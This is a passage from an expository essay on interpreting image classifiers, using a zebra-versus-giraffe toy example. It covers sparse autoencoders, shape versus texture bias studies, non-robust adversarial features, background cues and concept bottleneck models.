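Directions may owe their clarity more to the pictures than to what the network has learned. Klindt and colleagues found that K-means directions were clearer than neurons even in untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in language models. They compared trained models with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For a sample of directions from each, a language model wrote a description based on example texts, then used it to try to pick out the words that activated the direction. In many of the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained ones.

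However, the directions differed between the two kinds of model. In the random models, each one tended to respond to one or a few particular words. In the trained models, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as more abstract features would. The scores distinguished trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve structure already in its input. They recommend always including random networks as a comparison, but they don't dismiss the method.

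The same could happen with images. The activations of a convolutional network with random weights still depend on the stripes in a zebra photograph, so finding a clear "striped" direction isn't evidence that training created it or that the classifier uses it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after finding that linear classifiers trained on a language model's activations detected harmful requests better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's codes. This result is a reason to prefer a concept vector when a researcher already has labelled examples. It matters less when the aim is to discover features nobody has thought to label.

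In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued more broadly against the programme. They said that complex systems can rarely be reduced to simple mechanisms, that years of effort had produced little of practical use, and that researchers should start from patterns across the whole network. Their objection is stronger against a complete account of a large network than against an account of one small part, such as the curve detectors, where hand-written versions reproduced much of what the natural ones do.

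Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has questioned what he calls the "strong" feature hypothesis, roughly the idea that features account for everything a network does. This idea could fail if, for example, the toy network added a constant of 0.5 to the zebra score. That would bias the network towards "zebra" whenever a photograph is unclear, but no activation would represent the bias, so no dictionary learned from the activations could include it.

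### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Dictionary learning also assumes that a layer's activations are the sum of its features. A thought experiment shows that this can be false even if every feature is a single number that the network reads along a fixed direction.

A language model could have a feature for each of a thousand animals but store them in a space of only fifty dimensions, each corresponding to an attribute such as furriness, size or tail length. Each animal's direction would then be a fixed mixture of attributes. Some circuits would read the animal directions, for example to recall facts about elephants, and others would read the attribute directions, for example to infer that a furry animal might be a problem for someone with allergies.

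As a smaller example of the difficulty, suppose the zebra direction is 0.8 × stripes + 0.6 × hooves, where stripes and hooves are perpendicular directions of length one. A photograph of a zebra produces the activations (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the zebra direction receives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, and a circuit that reads the stripe direction receives 0.8.

| Description | Sum | Problem |
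|---|---|---|
| 1 × zebra | (0.8, 0.6) | leaves out stripes and hooves |
| 0.8 × stripes + 0.6 × hooves | (0.8, 0.6) | leaves out the zebra |
| All three features at full value | (1.6, 1.2) | twice the real activations |
| All three at half value | (0.8, 0.6) | codes differ from what the circuits read |

A dictionary of animals or a dictionary of attributes can account for all of the activations, leaving nothing for the other to explain, but neither describes the computation well. A circuit that uses size seems to have a thousand small connections in the animal dictionary, one from each animal, and a circuit that retrieves a fact about giraffes seems to have fifty in the attribute dictionary, one from each attribute. Using both dictionaries, with each feature at half its value, makes every circuit look complicated.

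A sparse autoencoder would probably learn features for animals rather than for their attributes, because each animal could then be represented with one active code instead of many. It could therefore learn a feature for "giraffe" and none for "long neck", even if the network used both.

Several people who discussed the example objected that the attributes are the real features. They argued that if an elephant is only a sum of attributes, the network has no separate representation of an elephant, so it couldn't represent a tiny pink elephant without a trunk or distinguish it from a rabbit with the same attributes.

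The reply was that the network can add the direction for "tiny" to the direction for "elephant", and circuits that read "elephant" will still respond. The two directions would interfere by about 1/√50, or 0.14. The network can't combine an elephant with every set of attributes, but a layer that stores many features in random directions can't hold many active features at once either. Calling the attributes basic also doesn't make the elephant circuit easier to find. One could equally call the neurons basic, since every direction is a mixture of neurons.

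Another objection was that further training could leave a network with two versions of the same feature. For example, a network might later learn how many points each animal's name is worth in Scrabble and store this as a new attribute. Old circuits would still respond to the old mixture of attributes, while new ones would respond to a mixture that includes the Scrabble score. A tool that labelled both mixtures "elephant" would hide the difference. The reply was that this is true, but further training can shift a feature's direction in any network, so a good tool should show two related features in either case.

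The example can also give each animal its own label by adding fifty dimensions in which each animal has a random direction. A critic suggested that a dictionary of labels and attributes would then explain the activations in the ordinary way. The reply was that the attributes aren't sparse, since every animal has some size and some furriness, and that the dictionary's codes would still not equal the numbers the circuits use. This version was supported less carefully, and its proponent wanted to check it again.

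One participant in the discussion proposed choosing the shortest description for each input. An ordinary rabbit would be described as "rabbit", and an unusually cute one as "rabbit" plus a little extra "cute". This requires a method for deciding when to use each list.

The thought experiment shows only that a network could work this way. In an image classifier, the problem is more likely to arise in the middle layers, where later neurons may use both animals and attributes. In the last hidden layer, only the class scores use the activations, and the weights show exactly which directions they use. The remedy proposed with the example extends this approach to the other layers. It first breaks the network's weights into simple circuits, then takes the directions those circuits use as the features.

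## Whether the classifier relies on necks and stripes

The single-neuron explanation assumes that a network represents stripes and necks in some form, and also that it uses them to tell zebras from giraffes, as a person would. But training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns no person would think of using, so the network need not rely on stripes or necks.

### Four kinds of cue

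Freiesleben distinguishes four kinds of cue that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes. The table adds an example of each for zebras and giraffes.

| Kind of cue | Sweaters and shoes | Zebras and giraffes |
|---|---|---|
| Defines the class | overall shape | the giraffe's long neck, the zebra's striped coat |
| Likely, and people use it | shoelaces | the zebra's short, upright mane |
| Likely, but people don't use it | the fine texture typical of sweaters | the fine grain of the fur where black meets white |
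| Spurious, or peculiar to the dataset | a certain color or background | savanna behind the animal |

The boundaries between the four kinds of cue are loose. Wild zebras live on grassland, so savanna is a reasonable cue in wildlife photography, but it becomes spurious when the classifier also has to handle zoos and stables. Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds. He also speculates that the useful cues people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

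### A cat with elephant skin

Stripes are a texture and a long neck is a shape, so it matters whether image classifiers rely more on texture or shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They made images whose shape and texture come from different objects, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 gave this image a probability of 63.9 per cent for "Indian elephant", and no cat was among its top three answers.

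The full test had 1,280 such images from 16 classes. The animal classes were bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant, with no zebra or giraffe. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1 per cent of the time, VGG-16 17.2 per cent, Inception V1 31.2 per cent and AlexNet 42.9 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues note that many of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

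The preference for texture came largely from the training pictures. When the researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, a ResNet-50 trained on the result chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. On ordinary ImageNet, texture and other small details are often enough to identify the class. A network that could only look at squares of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show a neck in proportion to a body, had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0 per cent of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0 per cent of the repainted ones.

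### A camel with zebra skin

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested a VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the texture of a different object, such as a camel with zebra skin. Half of the silhouettes were animals and half were manufactured objects.

The network gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's label for 14 of the 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of the 20 animals. It didn't recognise the textures on the animal silhouettes well either. On average, it gave the shape's label a probability of 1.75 per cent and the texture's label 3.73 per cent, so it usually answered something else.

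VGG-19 did better on plain black silhouettes. The right answer was among its top five for 13 of the 20 manufactured objects and 7 of the 20 animals, so it must have been using the outline in some way. Baker and colleagues then rearranged the parts of six silhouettes that the network could recognise. The right answer was still in its top five for five of the six, including a camel that people recognised only 40 per cent of the time when they saw the scrambled version for one second. When the researchers instead kept the overall shape and gave the outline jagged edges, people had no difficulty, but the network failed.

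Baker and colleagues concluded that these networks use short stretches of contour and have no access to an object's overall shape. They suggest that this particularly limits the networks with animals, which differ more in their proportions, such as the length of the neck relative to the body, than in the details of their outlines. A network might respond to the edges of a giraffe's neck without detecting that the neck is long. However, six silhouettes are too few to support such a general conclusion well, and VGG-19 dates from 2014.

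### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the earlier result. It argues that the images with conflicting cues favored texture, because style transfer copied colors and pieces of contour along with the texture and spread them over the background as well as the object. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on icons showing the classes' silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

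Tests that put cues in conflict also don't show how much a network relies on a cue when nothing contradicts it. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and removed color by converting the photographs to grayscale. Twenty people did the same task.

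| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The ordinary ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy without fine texture but lost most of it without local shape. It therefore relied most on local shape, which agrees better with Baker and colleagues than with a simple preference for texture. Modern training reduced this dependence considerably, and CLIP's results were closest to people's.

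Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that 88 per cent of them depended more on local shape than on texture. But zebra was among the classes with unusually low reliance on local shape, along with corn, spider's web and stone wall. All four have a repeated pattern that is still visible after the picture is cut into 36 squares and the squares are shuffled. If each square is about 37 pixels wide, one from a zebra's flank can still show several stripes.

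The shuffling result is the most direct evidence here that a classifier may recognize zebras by their stripes, but it is still indirect because shuffling also preserves other cues, such as black-and-white coloring and dry grass. The texture filter can't show whether the classifier relies on stripes either, because it keeps strong edges and may leave the broad stripes of a nearby zebra visible. Texture and local shape also overlap in stripes, since a striped coat is a texture and the edge of each stripe is part of a contour.

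Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes weaken a cue without fully removing it and can add artifacts, such as the borders between shuffled squares. Modern training methods also include distortions similar to some of those in the test, which may have helped the newer networks.

### Measuring shape and texture separately

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the same images for a different reason: many of them show neither cue clearly. When convolutional networks could choose among all the ImageNet classes, they correctly named the shape in 4 per cent of the images and the texture in 21 per cent. "Shape bias" depends only on the ratio between these two numbers, so it hides how low both are. A network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent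 right.

One test uses separate pictures for shape and texture. The shape pictures show white contours on black, and the texture pictures consist of rearranged patches from inside the object. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r over its pictures, where r is the rank of the correct class among all the network's answers. Suppose the correct class ranks first and second on two texture pictures, and second and fourth on two shape pictures. The texture score is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75 and the shape score is (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 0.375. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores, which is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.375), or 0.67.

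For an ordinary ResNet-50, the real figure was 0.49, which means almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate networks tended to be better with both cues.

The 0.49 figure is an average over classes that the researchers chose for either their shape (hourglasses and clocks) or their texture (strawberries, cheetahs and brain coral). The average therefore shows that the network can use either cue when that cue is distinctive, but not which one it uses for a particular animal. Cheetahs counted as a texture class because their fur identifies them better than their build does, and zebras would probably qualify for the same reason.

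### A wolf and an elephant from the same pieces

None of these tests isolates sensitivity to proportions, which a network needs to recognise a long neck. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that comes closer. It uses sets of 16 square pieces that can be arranged to form either of two objects, such as a wolf and an elephant. Since both pictures use the same pieces, only the arrangement distinguishes them. A network scores a point when it recognises both pictures, which guessing among the nine classes would achieve about 1 per cent of the time.

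Scores varied widely across the 86 networks. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.61 per cent. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size that learned from pictures with captions, scored 77.78 per cent, although the two were about equally accurate on ImageNet. Training on repainted pictures made networks choose shape over texture more often when the two conflicted, but it hardly improved their scores on this test, so ignoring texture is apparently a different skill from seeing how parts fit together.

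Doshi and colleagues also examined DINOv2, which scored 61.11 per cent. Its performance dropped sharply when they restricted each patch in its middle layers to information from the nearest one or two patches, but changed little when they restricted each patch to more distant ones. So at least some recent networks combine information across the whole picture, which they would need to do to compare a neck with a body. An older convolutional classifier may not, and one couldn't tell this from its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

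### Stripes against patches

A classifier could also recognize giraffes without detecting their necks, because their patchy coat is as distinctive a texture as stripes. If h2 in the toy network responded to brown patches instead of long necks, ordinary photographs of the two animals wouldn't reveal it, just as they can't show whether a neuron responds to stripes or to black-and-white coats. The network would then be comparing two textures, and the "neck" half of the explanation would be false.

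Given the evidence that convolutional networks handle proportions poorly, it seems at least as plausible that the classifier recognises giraffes by their patches as by their necks. None of the experiments above included a giraffe, but an experimenter could test this with pictures of giraffes whose necks are hidden and giraffes whose coats are plain brown. If the classifier is using patches, it should recognise the giraffes with hidden necks and have trouble with the plain brown ones.

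### Patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that networks rely on patterns people can't see, as well as visible features such as texture and shape. They argue that this explains adversarial examples.

They treat a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Let the label y be 1 for a zebra and −1 for a giraffe. A feature is *useful* if

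average of y × f(x) > 0

so that it tends to be positive for zebras and negative for giraffes. It is *robust* if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the worst small change to each picture. Suppose two features both equal 1 for every zebra and −1 for every giraffe. One measures bold stripes, and the largest permitted change can shift it by only 0.1. The other measures a faint pattern in the pixels, and the same amount of change can shift it by 1.5. Without an adversary, both averages are 1. With one, the average is 0.9 for the stripes and −0.5 for the faint pattern. Ordinary training sees no difference between the two features, because it never meets the adversary.

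To show that such features exist in real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took each photograph in CIFAR-10, picked another class at random and changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the photograph to that class. They then gave it that class as its label, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with good accuracy. Only the slight changes connected the pictures with their labels, so the changes that made the classifier answer "cat" must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

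In another experiment, the researchers rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features used by a classifier that resists adversarial examples. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures was much harder to fool. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), removing the other, non-robust features also made networks less accurate on natural images, as one would expect if those features carry real information.

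The experiments don't show that every adversarial example works like this. Ilyas and colleagues mention that another researcher built adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", or blind spots of one set of weights. The hidden patterns also may not be meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some are entangled with ordinary features and may be easier to interpret than they look. The pattern in the zebra example could be a faint trace of the stripes.

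In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) considers what follows if a network's cues are foreign to us. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language, and researchers use his name for networks that succeed through cues that won't work on other data. Boge worries about the opposite case, in which the cues are sound but nobody has a concept for them. The network's predictions would then be right for reasons that people couldn't follow.

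### Savanna and snow

A classifier can also rely on the background, which is easy to overlook. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille in which networks classified pictures better than chance even after the object was removed. Freiesleben gives the example of a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. The researchers had chosen the training photographs to cause this mistake, so the case shows only that a network can learn to use the background.

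How much a savanna background helps a classifier recognise zebras depends on the other classes. Suppose grassland appears in 90 per cent of zebra and giraffe photographs but only 10 per cent of horse photographs. Seeing grassland then multiplies the odds of "zebra" against "horse" by nine, but doesn't change the odds of "zebra" against "giraffe". Learning to detect grassland would therefore do little for a classifier trained on only zebras and giraffes, but it should help one trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The neurons that Singla and Feizi labelled spurious show that ImageNet classifiers do use backgrounds for many classes.

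### Why a list of concepts misses such cues

A researcher who suspects that the classifier relies on savanna can add "grass" to a list of concepts and test for it. But TCAV needs example pictures, and Freiesleben points out that nobody can collect them for a pattern nobody knows about.

Worse, a method that uses a list can give such a pattern a familiar name. Suppose a neuron responds to the fine grain of fur where black meets white. Network Dissection may well label it "striped", because it is active where there are stripes. A person would probably agree, because the photographs that activate it most all show zebras. Dictionary learning doesn't need a list and might find the pattern, but people would still name the direction by looking at the same kind of photographs.

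Synthesised images have a similar limitation, because researchers deliberately suppress the fine noise in them. Ilyas and colleagues object that this hides patterns the network uses. They argue that an explanation can't be both faithful and easy to understand unless researchers change how the network is trained.

### From the image to attributes to the class

One such change is to make the network predict the attributes before it predicts the animal. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) did this in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, using the original Animals with Attributes dataset. They trained a separate classifier for each of 85 attributes, then used a table of animals and their attributes to determine the class. A small version of the table might look like this:

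| Animal | Striped | Long neck | Hooves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | no | yes |
| Giraffe | no | yes | yes |
| Horse | no | no | yes |
| Tiger | yes | no | no |

Suppose the attribute classifiers give a photograph probabilities of 0.9 for stripes, 0.2 for a long neck and 0.95 for hooves. In a simplified version of the method, the score for zebra is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68, because a zebra should have stripes and hooves but no long neck. The scores for horse, tiger and giraffe are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.02.

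The system was designed to recognise animals from descriptions, without training photographs of them, just as someone who had never seen a zebra could find one from the description "a striped horse". On ten kinds of animal left out of training, it was right about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Zebra and giraffe were among the 40 kinds used for training.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network's designers choose a set of attributes, such as stripes, and give one layer a neuron for each. Each neuron is trained to output its attribute's correct value, and the layers after it receive only these values.

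This lets a person correct the network's reasoning. In the toy network, the zebra score is 2s − n and the giraffe score is 2n − s, where s is the network's estimate for stripes and n is its estimate for a long neck. For a zebra standing in deep shade, the network estimates s = 0.2 and n = 0.4.

| | Striped | Long neck | Zebra score | Giraffe score | Zebra probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's estimate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
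| After correcting "striped" | 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 0.86 |

If a person who can see stripes in the image changes one number, the value of the stripe neuron, the classifier's answer changes from giraffe to zebra. In an ordinary network, nobody would know which number to change.

Koh and colleagues tested their models on photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 attributes such as wing color and beak shape. The version that learned attributes and species together was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for a network without the attribute layer. Learning the two separately lowered accuracy to about 76 per cent. The larger drawback is that the method needs labelled concepts, which, as Freiesleben notes, most datasets lack. Rewarding selectivity in neurons during training, as Leavitt and Morcos did, needs no such labels, but it doesn't control what the neurons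 will represent.

### When "striped" means more than stripes

A neuron labeled "striped" can still carry other information. If it outputs 0.9 for zebras and 1.0 for tigers, both values mean "striped", but the next layer can use the difference to tell the animals apart. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this effect, called leakage, in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Training attributes and classes together encourages leakage, because any extra information about the class reduces the error. Some of the joint version's accuracy may come from leakage.

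Leakage also undermines corrections. If the next layer has learned to map 1.0 to "tiger", correcting a shaded zebra's value from 0.2 to 1.0 will make the classifier label it a tiger.

The neuron may also respond to the wrong part of the picture. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used heat maps to see which pixels affected each attribute, and the highlighted areas often had little to do with the attribute's name. This can easily happen when labels describe whole classes, as in Animals with Attributes, because a network can match the labels by recognising a zebra from any cue, including the savanna, and then outputting every attribute listed for zebras. The network would then infer the attributes from the class, whereas the design intends it to infer the class from the attributes.

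The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each attribute to 0 or 1 before passing it on, so that 0.9 and 1.0 both become 1. Rounding lowers accuracy when the list of attributes is too short to separate the classes. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the rounding but use the other attributes when predicting each one. They also add a separate path for information that the attributes don't cover. The attribute neurons are then less likely to carry that information, but the class no longer depends on the attributes alone, so a reader has to check how much each decision depends on the separate path.

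Rounding does not stop a neuron from responding to grass instead of stripes. Preventing that requires labels that mark where the stripes are, or at least whether they are visible in each photograph. Outlines would probably help, since they seemed to make the concept vectors that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested less dependent on backgrounds, but someone has to draw them for every attribute.
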